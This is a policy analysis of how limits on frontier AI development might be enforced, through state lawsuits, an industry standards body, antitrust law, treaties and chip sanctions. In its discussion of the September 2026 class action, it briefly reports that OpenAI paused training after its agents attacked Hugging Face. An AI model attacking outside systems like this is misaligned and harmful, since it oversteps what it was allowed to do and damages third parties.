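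States can also obtain commitments directly from developers. When OpenAI restructured its for-profit business in October 2025, it made commitments to the attorneys general of California and Delaware about its nonprofit's control and its handling of safety. In May 2026 a coalition of more than 50 labour, charitable and civic groups asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to reopen the agreement, arguing that evidence from Musk's lawsuit against Altman showed OpenAI putting profit ahead of its mission (Economic Security Project, *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition*, 2026). An agreement with an attorney general is harder to rewrite than a company policy, but it still depends on the attorney general's willingness to enforce it.

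Private groups have also sued under the Unfair Competition Law. LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that, four days before California sued, four advocacy organisations sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX to try to halt further development. Their case relies heavily on the companies' own warnings. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that the future of AI goes very badly, and Anthropic's statement to investors that the insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe. Unlike the attorney general, private plaintiffs must show that the conduct cost them money or property.

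The two California cases might encourage developers to promise less and warn less. Bonta is using OpenAI's reassurances against it, while the advocacy groups are using the companies' open warnings about danger against them. SB 53 and the EU's AI Act limit how far the largest developers can retreat into silence by requiring them to tell the public or regulators how they manage severe risks.

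## Enforcement by an association of rival AI developers

An association of AI developers could start work without a treaty or a new law, and its members would understand one another's models better than most governments do. But it might have to punish its richest member. American antitrust law also restricts what rivals may agree to do and whom they may exclude.

### The planned Standards Authority

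Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were discussing such a body before Dario Amodei published an essay calling for slower AI development on 12 September 2026, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. Three days later, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with the other two to create it, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, relays the tentative name, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, and a hoped-for launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. It does not seem to have launched by early December.

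The authority would write rules for reporting safety incidents, support outside organisations that test models before release, and set qualifications for auditors, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*. It would also define how developers' voluntary commitments should work in practice, which could settle disputes such as whether Google's experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro counted as a release. The working group was still debating whether the authority should test models itself. Some members thought the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government unit that now tests them, had too few resources.

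Stan notes that the companies have not set out any enforcement powers. Membership is also unsettled. 李 reports in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that the first round of evaluations would probably leave out Meta and many developers of open models, although the standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. Until then, Meta could develop at full speed while its rivals kept to a limit.

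The three companies had first wanted the federal government to oversee the authority. 李 reports that the White House drafted an order but dropped the idea after Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, publicly opposed it. Officials then told the three to seek consensus within the industry before the government got involved.

### What makes FINRA's penalties work

The companies' model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit that polices American stockbrokers. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, proposed a similar body for AI on 14 July, according to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026). FINRA oversees more than 3,000 firms and 600,000 brokers. It writes rules, inspects firms' records, and can fine firms, expel them, or bar a person from the industry for life. In 2021 it fined the trading app Robinhood $57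 million and ordered it to pay customers about $13 million.

These penalties work because federal law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to join FINRA, so a firm that refuses to pay a fine risks losing its business. FINRA has little power over someone who has already left or been expelled. Its predecessor expelled Fiero Brothers, barred the firm's owner and fined them $1 million. They didn't pay, and in 2011 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA had no authority to sue for the money.

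FINRA also answers to a public regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which approves its rules and hears appeals against its penalties. In 2024 another appeals court temporarily barred FINRA from expelling a firm, Alpine Securities, before the SEC had reviewed the case. A regulator also backed INPO, the nuclear operators' association. The Standards Authority, as the companies now plan it, would have neither compulsory membership nor a public supervisor. Without them, it might be unable to make a member pay a penalty even if it copied FINRA's rules.

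### Benefits the association could withhold

Without legal powers, the association would have to rely on outcasting, which means denying violators the benefits of membership. But it would not control most of the benefits that matter to a leading developer.

| Benefit | Who controls it | How much a leading developer needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Threat information | The developers that discover the threats | Somewhat; it finds many threats itself |
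| Certification | The association | Very little, unless customers, insurers or governments ask for it |
| Cloud capacity | Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other providers | A great deal if it rents its chips, hardly at all if it owns them |
| Insurance | Private insurers | Somewhat; it can pay ordinary claims itself |
| Customers | The customers | A great deal, but they may prefer the best model to the safest company |

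Threat information would be the easiest to withhold, since members already control it, but withholding it would be dangerous. If an offender stopped receiving warnings about new jailbreaks, criminals could use those jailbreaks on its models, and most of the victims would be people outside the association. The offender would probably also stop sharing its own discoveries with the other members.

Losing cloud capacity could stop a developer from training its next model. Anthropic rents much of its capacity from Amazon and Google, which both own stakes in it. They would lose revenue and damage their investments by cutting it off. Google is also Anthropic's competitor, so a court might see the cut-off as an attack on a rival. Google trains its models on its own chips in its own data centres, so the same penalty would barely affect it.

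American nuclear plant operators must carry insurance, but frontier AI developers face no comparable rule. An insurer could still charge an uncertified developer more to cover ordinary risks, though the premium would be small compared with the revenue from a leading model.

Certification is the most promising benefit because the association would control it directly. Its value would depend on how many customers insisted on it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer with annual sales of $50 billion could gain $6 billion in extra sales by breaking a limit. If 30% of its sales are to customers that want the certificate, and half of those customers leave while the certificate is suspended, a six-month suspension costs the developer $3.75 billion, which is less than it gains from the breach. A one-year suspension costs $7.5 billion, which is enough to deter the developer if the chance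 of detection is above 80%. Customers that depend on one company's model might not leave so readily.

Members could also agree in advance to pay for a breach. Each might deposit $2 billion with a bank and forfeit the money if an independent arbitrator ruled that it had broken the agreement. Companies sometimes accept binding arbitration, as clothing brands did when they signed the Bangladesh Accord. But courts generally refuse to enforce contract terms that illegally restrain trade, so if the limit a member broke was itself an illegal restraint, the member would probably not have to forfeit its deposit.

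### How antitrust law treats a pacing agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A pacing agreement, in which developers limit how fast they increase capability, would raise three questions in court:

1. Did the companies agree? A developer may slow down by itself for any reason. Similar behaviour isn't enough to prove an agreement, and since a 2007 Supreme Court ruling a lawsuit must offer facts that suggest a real one.
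2. Is the agreement automatically illegal? Lawyers call such agreements illegal "per se". They include fixing prices, dividing up customers and jointly cutting output. The court does not ask why the companies did it or whether anybody suffered.
3. If it isn't automatically illegal, does it do competition more good than harm? Courts call this case-by-case weighing the "rule of reason".

The second question may decide the case. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a court could treat a pacing agreement as a cut in output, and that a safety motive would then be unlikely to justify it. An agreement written as a commitment to invest jointly in safety research, with each company setting its own timetable, would be much easier to defend in court than one written as a commitment to slow down together.

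Courts may give safety little weight even under the rule of reason. In 1978 a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price argued before the Supreme Court that low bids would lead to careless work and dangerous structures. The Court rejected this defence because the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition is good for the public, and an industry can't escape the law by arguing that it isn't. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, the antitrust scholar Felstead (2026) expects courts to resist the same argument about AI, though he allows that they might be more lenient where the risk is catastrophic and falls mostly on people who never bought anything from the companies.

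Developers would do better to argue that their cooperation improves competition. For example, if joint testing makes models more reliable, hospitals and banks may buy models when they otherwise would have bought none. A court can weigh that benefit against the harm to competition.

According to Felstead, a pause is more likely to hold if members make firm commitments, notify one another, verify compliance and punish defectors, but these measures also help a plaintiff prove that the companies had an agreement and what its terms were. A vague promise that nobody checks is legally safer, but it gives competitors little reason to slow down.

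A private plaintiff who wins an antitrust suit collects three times its actual loss, and each company in an illegal agreement can be liable for the whole amount. If customers had lost $1 billion, one developer might have to pay $3 billion. State attorneys general can also sue, even if the federal government has decided not to.

### A checkpoint, a compute cap and an expulsion

Holland & Knight describe a capability checkpoint as one possible form of coordination. If a model could exploit software flaws by itself at a certain success rate, it would have to pass agreed safety tests before its developer released it or developed it further. This rule resembles an ordinary product standard, which courts usually weigh case by case because standards can help buyers. The rule is easier to defend if developers may proceed as fast as they like once their models pass.

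Felstead compares several versions of a stricter plan by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under the plan, a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers pause work on similar models until someone finds a remedy. Antitrust risk is low if each company decides for itself whether to pause. The risk is higher if each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses, because one company's failure still stops another's work. If the companies promise each other to pause, a court might find the agreement automatically illegal.

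Rivals can also misuse a safety standard. In 1980 the makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring wanted to keep plastic pipes out of an influential American safety code. They recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and vote at its annual meeting, which rejected plastic pipes by 394 votes to 390. A plastic pipe manufacturer sued, and in 1988 the Supreme Court ruled that the largest maker of the steel pipes was not immune from antitrust law. An AI association could reduce this danger by letting people with no stake in any developer decide what the tests require.

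A compute cap is harder to defend than a checkpoint. It would limit the processing capacity each member could use for training, one of the main things developers compete on. If three companies had each planned to spend $10 billion on a training run and agreed on a cap that cut this to $4 billion, each would save $6 billion without fearing that the others would overtake it, and customers would get weaker models. A plaintiff could argue that safety was an excuse for saving money, and the companies' accounts would support the claim. Amodei has also suggested limits on the structure of training runs and on the use of AI to improve AI, and these would face much the same objection.

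Two Supreme Court cases bear on expelling a competitor. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the Exchange had ordered its members to cut their direct wire connections to a nonmember securities dealer in Texas. It gave him no notice and refused to explain. The Court said that such a boycott would normally be illegal. The Exchange's duty under federal law to police its members might have justified the order if the dealer had been given a chance to answer the charges.

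*Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985) was more favourable to associations. A buying cooperative of about 100 office-supply shops had expelled one of them without a hearing. The shop could still buy at the same prices, but it lost its share of the yearly profits. The Court held that the expulsion was not automatically illegal unless the cooperative had market power or exclusive control of something shops needed to compete. The lack of a hearing did not by itself make the expulsion illegal.

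Under that test, a new association could probably expel a developer with little legal risk if nobody asked for its certificate, but expulsion would then have little effect on the developer. If large customers refused to buy from uncertified companies, expulsion would hurt the developer, so a court would examine it much more closely. The association could defend its decision more easily if it had published its standard, given written reasons and held a hearing before people who don't work for competitors.

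The association would run an even greater risk if it told cloud providers or customers to stop dealing with the offender. In the 1930s the Fashion Originators' Guild, a group of American dress manufacturers, refused to sell to shops that stocked copies of its members' designs. It sent investigators into shops, held its own hearings and fined members who broke its rules. In 1941 the Supreme Court found the boycott illegal and rejected the harm done by copying as a defence.

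An American exemption would not remove the obstacle of European rules. The EU treaty expressly prohibits agreements that limit "technical development". In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they had agreed with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. Lawyers for AI developers would stress that their clients were holding back a dangerous technology, not a cleaner one as the carmakers had, but the treaty makes no general exception for that.

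### The class action of September 2026

In September, Amodei called for slower improvement in AI so that safety work could keep up (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). He asked the American government to help companies discuss this, or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (quoted in CBS News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*). Sam Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption before starting work.

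Six days later, on 18 September, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in federal court in California. They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. According to Huamani (2026), *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, the plaintiffs argue that the companies agreed to slow down when Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly endorsed Amodei's proposals on the day he published them, and that slower progress makes a subscription worth less.

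The plaintiffs object to rival companies settling among themselves whether to slow down. They accept that each company may slow down by itself, according to Hindustan Times' *'Violates antitrust laws'*, and that companies may ask the government for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). As early evidence of coordination, they cite a July statement in which senior employees of several developers acknowledged the competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

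The plaintiffs may struggle to prove an agreement, since praising an essay doesn't commit a company to any particular limit. OpenAI had also paused some of its training before the essay appeared, in response to its agents' attack on Hugging Face, which suggests it had its own reasons for the pause. The private talks about a standards body could matter more if documents showed that the companies had discussed release dates or the speed of development. The subscribers would also have to show what better models they would otherwise have received, and when.

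The case seems to be at an early stage. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026), dated 8 November, still calls it a new lawsuit, and there appears to have been no ruling by early December. Even a weak case can affect companies' behavior, because their lawyers must now assume that plaintiffs will read every public statement about pacing.

### The government's response

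Amodei had asked for a narrow waiver, but according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies also approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said in September, in remarks that Mondaq quotes. He meant that established companies may want rules that keep new competitors out.

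Stanley Woodward, who oversees antitrust enforcement at the Justice Department, was more welcoming but also thought that existing law left developers enough room to cooperate on safety. He offered a meeting to any frontier developer with a concern, and the department was reportedly considering new guidance. Woodward pointed to a 2014 statement in which the Justice Department and the FTC said companies could generally share technical information about cyber threats. A similar statement could cover jailbreaks, incident reports and defensive methods. Mondaq cautions that such a statement would not necessarily cover agreements on the pace of development or release dates.

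The two agencies were already revising their 2000 general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). Felstead reports that several organisations asked the agencies to protect safety work by AI developers. No antitrust guidance on AI safety seems to have come out so far. The Justice Department announced AI guidance on 3 December, but STL.News' *DOJ AI Compliance Guidance Targets Corporate Risk* (2026) describes it as advice to prosecutors on judging a company's internal compliance programme.

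Developers can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it currently intends to challenge a proposed arrangement. The review need not take long, since the department and the FTC aimed to answer urgent requests within seven days during the Covid-19 pandemic in 2020. But a favourable letter would not stop subscribers or a state from suing, although a court might find its reasoning persuasive.

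### Whether developers need an exemption

Supporters of an antitrust exemption argue that legal uncertainty alone can prevent useful cooperation. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) warns that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter joint testing, information sharing and the pooling of resources. An essay in Lawfare adds that companies already have a commercial reason to cut corners on safety, so even a small legal risk may be enough to stop them from cooperating. It suggests that Congress could create an exemption like the one it gave companies that share cybersecurity information.

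A 1984 law, which Congress later widened, also gives joint research some protection. Courts must weigh joint research projects case by case, and companies that notify the government in advance owe only actual damages if they lose. This could help developers that design a safety test together. But Holland & Knight calls the protection partial, and the law generally does not cover an agreement that limits each company's own research outside the project.

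Opponents of an antitrust waiver think developers are asking for too much. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, said that genuine work on safety and security needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, argued that existing laws cover dangerous or defective products. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also thinks the law leaves more room for joint safety work than the demand for a waiver implies. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the demand "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

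The suspicion of commercial motives has some basis. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race when its chief executive proposed slowing it. A limit that holds every company in place hurts the leader less than it hurts companies trying to catch up. 李 reports fears that the Standards Authority could become a barrier for developers of open models, who might have to meet standards they had no part in writing. A leader can want a slower race for honest reasons and still profit from it, so an exemption would need to protect companies outside the agreement, whatever the motives behind that agreement.

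The U.S. Chamber of Commerce put the question to a panel of antitrust experts in November for *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed a formal exemption, though many wanted guidance from the agencies. One noted that industries have often used safety as a pretext for standards that hurt competitors. Another objected to letting regulators weigh safety against lost competition at all, arguing that other social goals would soon be weighed the same way. The Chamber, a business lobby, published only a selection of the comments, without names, so they are better evidence of the range of expert opinion than of how common each view is.

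The two sides are often talking about different conduct. Sharing jailbreaks, running joint tests and reporting incidents are probably lawful if companies don't discuss prices or release plans, and clear guidance would reassure most companies. A shared compute cap with penalties is probably unlawful, and guidance can't change that. Those who say existing law is sufficient are in effect accepting that rivals aren't allowed to agree on a cap.

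Congress could impose a limit itself instead of letting developers agree on one. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution, because a company that obeys a binding law is not conspiring with its competitors, but also the least likely in the near term. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) sets out principles for AI legislation and steps that Anthropic was taking voluntarily. A law could also make membership of a standards body compulsory and put a public regulator above it, as Congress did for stockbrokers. An antitrust exemption would do neither, so Meta could still refuse to join, and the association could only deny it a certificate it had not requested.

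## Enforcement through states: treaties, market access and chips

A limit that Congress imposed on American developers would not bind developers in China. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A government that wants a limit to hold abroad therefore needs a treaty.

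Under the treaty, as in seabed mining, each state would have to license, inspect and punish its own companies. The Chemical Weapons Convention works the same way. In 1998 Congress passed a law applying it to American chemical companies, which answer to American authorities if they break the rules. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) suggests making access to chips depend on compliance. A company would notify its government before a very large training run, submit a risk assessment and accept audits of its data centres. If it refused, the government could stop it from accumulating enough chips for the run.

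If a state fails to control its companies, the other parties have to impose sanctions on it. A government that approved a forbidden training run could not claim that it had done its best to control the company, a defense open to states that sponsor seabed mining.

### Certifying national regulators

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify states instead of companies. A few major states could found it and agree on minimum standards. The organisation would then check whether each state's rules met those standards and whether the state enforced them.

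Access to trade would make the certificate valuable. Certified states would have to ban imports of goods that contain AI from uncertified states, and the standards could also require them to stop exporting specialised chips to those states. As with the Montreal Protocol's trade bans, a state that stayed out would lose more trade as more of its trading partners joined.

One model for this plan is the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency that sets standards for national aviation regulators. The American regulator checks whether its foreign counterparts meet those standards. It downgraded Mexico in May 2021, and Mexican airlines could not add flights to the United States until September 2023, however safe an individual airline was. The airlines therefore had a strong reason to press their government to improve its regulator. An AI developer shut out of foreign markets might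 do the same.

Products that involve AI are harder to identify than aircraft. A car may run an AI model, or its maker may only have used one to write the software or design the brakes. A ban covering all these uses would hit most of a country's exports and hurt the importing countries, which might hesitate to apply it. A ban covering only AI services would be easier to enforce, but it would put little pressure on a government whose AI developer sold mainly at home.

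The plan also leaves out AI that states build for military or intelligence purposes. In *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack expect those systems to need separate rules. Without such rules, a government could protect a favoured developer by declaring the developer's next training run a military project.

### The draft agreement of November 2025

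Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction. Their draft treaty would halt progress towards artificial superintelligence, possibly for decades. They define superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, the draft limits the number of operations used in training.

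| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval or monitoring |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ | Report in advance, use only approved methods, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |
| More than 10²³ of further training on an existing model | Banned |

Developers had already passed the upper limit when Scher and colleagues proposed it. For example, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train.

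Each state would have 120 days to place every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s in a site it had declared to the treaty's technical body. In 2025, 16 H100s cost about $500,000. Companies could keep their chips, and large data centres could stay where they were, but inspectors would have continuing access. Scher and colleagues chose 16 because a group that size would need about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴.

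The most controversial part of the draft is a ban on research into better training methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. After four years at that rate, a model that now takes 10²⁴ operations to train would take about 1.2 × 10²², barely enough to require monitoring. Without the research ban, the chip limits would have to keep falling until they covered home computers.

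Enforcement would start with questions and could end with force:

1. A state that suspects a breach notifies the other state, which has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself.
2. The Executive Council, which at first consists only of the United States and China, can order an inspection of a suspect site. The accused state must admit the inspectors within 24 hours.
3. If the Council finds a breach, it can require more monitoring, make the state give up chips or call for sanctions.
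4. As a last resort, states may take "protective actions", which include sabotaging computers, seizing chips and bombing data centres.

A state with credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence may use force without waiting for the Council, which would review the action afterwards. The state should normally try sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council first, but it may skip them in an emergency.

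### Chips as a sanction

Cutting off chips would hit a developer more directly than a ban on its country's exports. Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, under which a state could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its regulation of AI. He compares the chip supply chain with that for nuclear technology, where each item that exporters jointly control has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide. Many steps in making AI chips depend on just one to three companies, such as TSMC and ASML. The fast memory that AI chips need has only two or three main producers.

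The main weakness of this sanction is that it takes effect slowly, because a developer can keep using the chips it already owns. A developer with 100,000 H100s, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, could pass the draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations in about seven hours and finish a run of 10²⁶ in 29 days. Losing its suppliers would hold back its later models but would not stop that run.

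States could act faster if they could switch off one another's chips. Scher and colleagues mention "killswitches" that American and Chinese officials would install in each other's chip clusters, and hardware locks that several governments would have to approve regularly to keep the chips running. They left both out of the draft. A state would have to trust that a rival would not use the switch in an unrelated dispute, and the locks would have to withstand attack by that state's own engineers.

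The United States has restricted China's access to the best chips since October 2022, and the Netherlands and Japan later limited exports of chipmaking equipment. Chinese developers have continued to build strong models. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) puts the American lead at about seven months. That lead might have been smaller without the controls, but the controls also gave China a reason to build its own chip industry, which would weaken the same sanction in future.

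Countries that sell chips may not want to keep up a ban either. VOA reports that the United States now lets Nvidia sell its H200 processors to China under licence. Once exports bring in revenue and give a government leverage in trade talks, it has more to lose by stopping them over a safety breach.

### Leaving the agreement

A state that wants to escape sanctions may try to leave the treaty. Finke reviewed eight treaties or groups of treaties, covering weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer, and found none that set out specific conditions for ending the whole treaty. Most of the weapons treaties let a member withdraw if it decided that "extraordinary events" threatened its supreme interests. In 2002 the United States left the treaty limiting anti-missile systems, saying it hindered defence against terrorists and "rogue states". Many governments do not recognise North Korea's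 2003 withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but that did not stop the country from building nuclear weapons.

Finke's own proposal assumes that the NATO countries and China have agreed to a limit on training compute and can't switch off one another's chips. A great power's main reason to comply would then be its reputation. That reason weakens if a state expects advanced AI to make trade with the others less important.

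| | Scher and colleagues | Finke |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Unlimited | Five years, with a possible two-year extension |
| Notice of withdrawal | 12 months | 4 months |
| Duty before leaving | Hand over or disable large groups of chips and chipmaking equipment | None specified |
| How the limits could be relaxed | Expert agreement that developers can build superintelligence safely, among other possible conditions | A new organisation proposes conditions, which the members must accept |

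Finke's notice period for withdrawal is short because members may need to respond to a country outside the agreement. The fastest frontier data centre so far was built in about four months, so an outsider that obtained enough chips could catch up while the members were still bound. If no outsider could develop frontier AI, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

A short notice period also helps a member that wants to cheat. If it keeps its chips, it can prepare a large training run during the four months and start the day it leaves. Scher and colleagues try to prevent this by requiring the departing state to give up its chips first, and by warning that it could still face protective actions. But a government that is leaving to train a forbidden model has little reason to hand over its chips, and if it refuses, the other states are left with sanctions or force.

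### A breach with the government's approval

Suppose a medium-sized country has joined an agreement that combines the Scher draft's limits with the trade bans Trager and colleagues propose. Its leading developer wants to train a model with 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times the limit. The government approves because it thinks the model will strengthen its armed forces and create a national champion. The developer starts the run on 100,000 H100s.

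Inspectors at the data centre report the run on the first day. The government uses its five days to reply that the run is a medical research project. The United States and China reject this explanation, order an inspection and find a breach. If nobody delays, this takes about a week, and the run is a quarter complete by then.

If a country breaks the treaty, TSMC and the memory makers stop supplying it with chips, and the other parties ban its AI products. A developer there that sells $10 billion a year, 70% of it abroad, would lose $7 billion in annual sales and couldn't replace its chips as they age. The developer may then want to stop, but its government could cover the losses or order it to continue.

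The government retaliates by expelling the inspectors and putting tariffs on American and Chinese goods. Like Antigua in its gambling dispute, it probably hurts its own consumers more than its opponents.

**Withdrawal.** The government gives 12 months' notice that it will leave the treaty, but refuses to hand over its chips. The training run will finish long before then. The other parties must now accept the model, persuade the government to stop the run, or disable the data centre by force.

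The system has a reasonable chance of working against this country if the United States and China agree and act within weeks. It is much less likely to work if one of them is the offender.

| Step | China is the offender | The United States is the offender |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | China can block it | The United States can block it |
| Loss of chips | Painful but slow, since China makes some of its own | Hard to arrange, since American companies design most AI chips |
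| Loss of markets | Developers keep a very large home market | Developers lose foreign sales but keep their biggest customers |
| Retaliation | Limits on rare-earth exports | Tariffs, chip restrictions, threats to allies' security |
| Withdrawal | Nobody can make it surrender its chips | Nobody can make it surrender its chips |
| Force | Risk of nuclear war | Risk of nuclear war |

If the United States or China were accused of a violation, enforcement would fail first at the finding of guilt. The draft requires the Executive Council to decide by consensus and doesn't exclude the accused from the vote, so the accused could block a finding. In a council of two, excluding the accused would leave China alone to convict the United States, or the reverse, and the verdict would persuade nobody. The draft allows a larger council, which would help, but the offender could still veto any action if the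 case were referred to the Security Council.

The other parties could impose sanctions without a formal finding. If China were the offender, the United States and its allies could tighten their existing chip controls. China could respond by restricting exports of rare-earth magnets, as it did in April 2025 during a tariff dispute. Those restrictions forced some foreign carmakers to stop production within weeks.

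If the United States were the offender, an effective chip sanction would need Taiwan and the Netherlands to act against a country they depend on for security. The most advanced chipmaking machines from the Dutch company ASML contain American parts, which gives Washington influence over who can buy them. The European Union could use its AI Act against an American developer, but Washington might respond with tariffs. In August 2025, Trump threatened tariffs against countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies.

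The remaining deterrent between the two great powers is that if one broke the agreement, the other would resume its own development. This threat is credible because neither would want to be left behind, but carrying it out would restart the race that the agreement was meant to stop.

### Sovereignty, escalation and concentrated power

Governments may not want foreign inspectors to enter data centres that hold military secrets or to decide what their companies may build. Trager and colleagues' plan is less intrusive, since each state would write its own laws and the organisation would only check them. Scher and colleagues would use more automated monitoring and fewer foreign visits to sensitive sites, and would forbid inspectors to remove data. Finke's reason for respecting sovereignty is practical, since a state that can't leave legally is more likely to cheat. Each of these concessions makes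 the limit less reliable, either by giving inspectors less access or by making it easier for states to leave.

Escalation is a more serious problem for the Scher draft. A government could mistake a permitted project for a forbidden one and bomb it, or use the treaty as an excuse to attack a rival. Scher and colleagues reply that states already use force to stop dangerous weapons programmes, and that clear rules would make the threat more effective and harder to misuse. Under the draft, an attacker would have to publish its reasons, name its targets and say when it would stop. It could not seize territory or try to change the target's government. The other parties would promise not to retaliate against a measured action.

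The state under attack may not keep that promise. Iran shut out the IAEA's inspectors after the 2025 bombing of its nuclear sites. An attack on a data centre might similarly delay one training run and lead the state to hide the next. The draft's rules might still restrain states that wanted to look law-abiding, but they would do little in a crisis between the United States and China.

The draft would also concentrate power in those two countries. Together, they could change its limits or amend any article without the other parties' consent. A country that disliked the change could leave only by giving up its large groups of chips. Scher and colleagues defend the arrangement as reflecting who leads in AI, and they expect that a smaller group could respond more quickly. The Council could admit other countries later, but its first two members would choose them.

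Governments could also use the monitoring of chips and researchers to control their own people. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this risk but think the present course is worse. If a company built a superintelligence that followed its orders, they argue, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in the world. They propose narrow legal powers, openness and control by several countries as safeguards. Their argument will persuade people who expect superintelligence soon, but it gives those who doubt that it is coming little reason to accept the surveillance.

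### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China agreed at a summit in September 2026 to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China's State Council called it the "AI Dialogue", according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Both said it was meant for exchanging views on risks and benefits.

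Neither the dialogue nor the channel has any means of verification or enforcement, as War on the Rocks (2026) points out. The website compares them to Cold War confidence-building measures, such as the Moscow–Washington hotline of 1963, which helped rivals avoid misunderstandings without limiting their weapons. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that it was unclear at the time which incidents would call for a warning. In mid-November, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

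Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen that month. Before the meeting, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to share good practice on testing advanced models before release (Business Standard's *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026)). He later said the leaders had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA reports that no written statement from the talks included this, so neither government could easily hold the other to it.

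A limit on AI training looks unlikely. Around the time of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" that would control or stifle the technology. China's latest five-year plan calls on the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology. War on the Rocks adds that great powers have little interest in new arms control agreements, that cheating on AI limits would be hard to detect, and that neither side knows how large a military advantage it might be giving up.

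Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement does not exist. They think leaders who understood the danger would change their minds, and suggest starting with smaller steps. Secure communication channels come early in their plan, followed by advance notice of large training runs and only later by binding limits. The Cold War offers some support for this order, since the first American–Soviet agreement to limit nuclear missiles came nine years after the two countries set up a hotline. The comparison is limited, however, because those governments controlled their own missiles and could count many of the other side's from satellites.

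Even the incident channel depends on information that the two governments may not have. Lee and Hedlin note in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no American federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. China's government has more power over its companies, but it divides oversight among several agencies and has no central body for AI safety. The main American testing agency has a budget of $15 million a year, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart.
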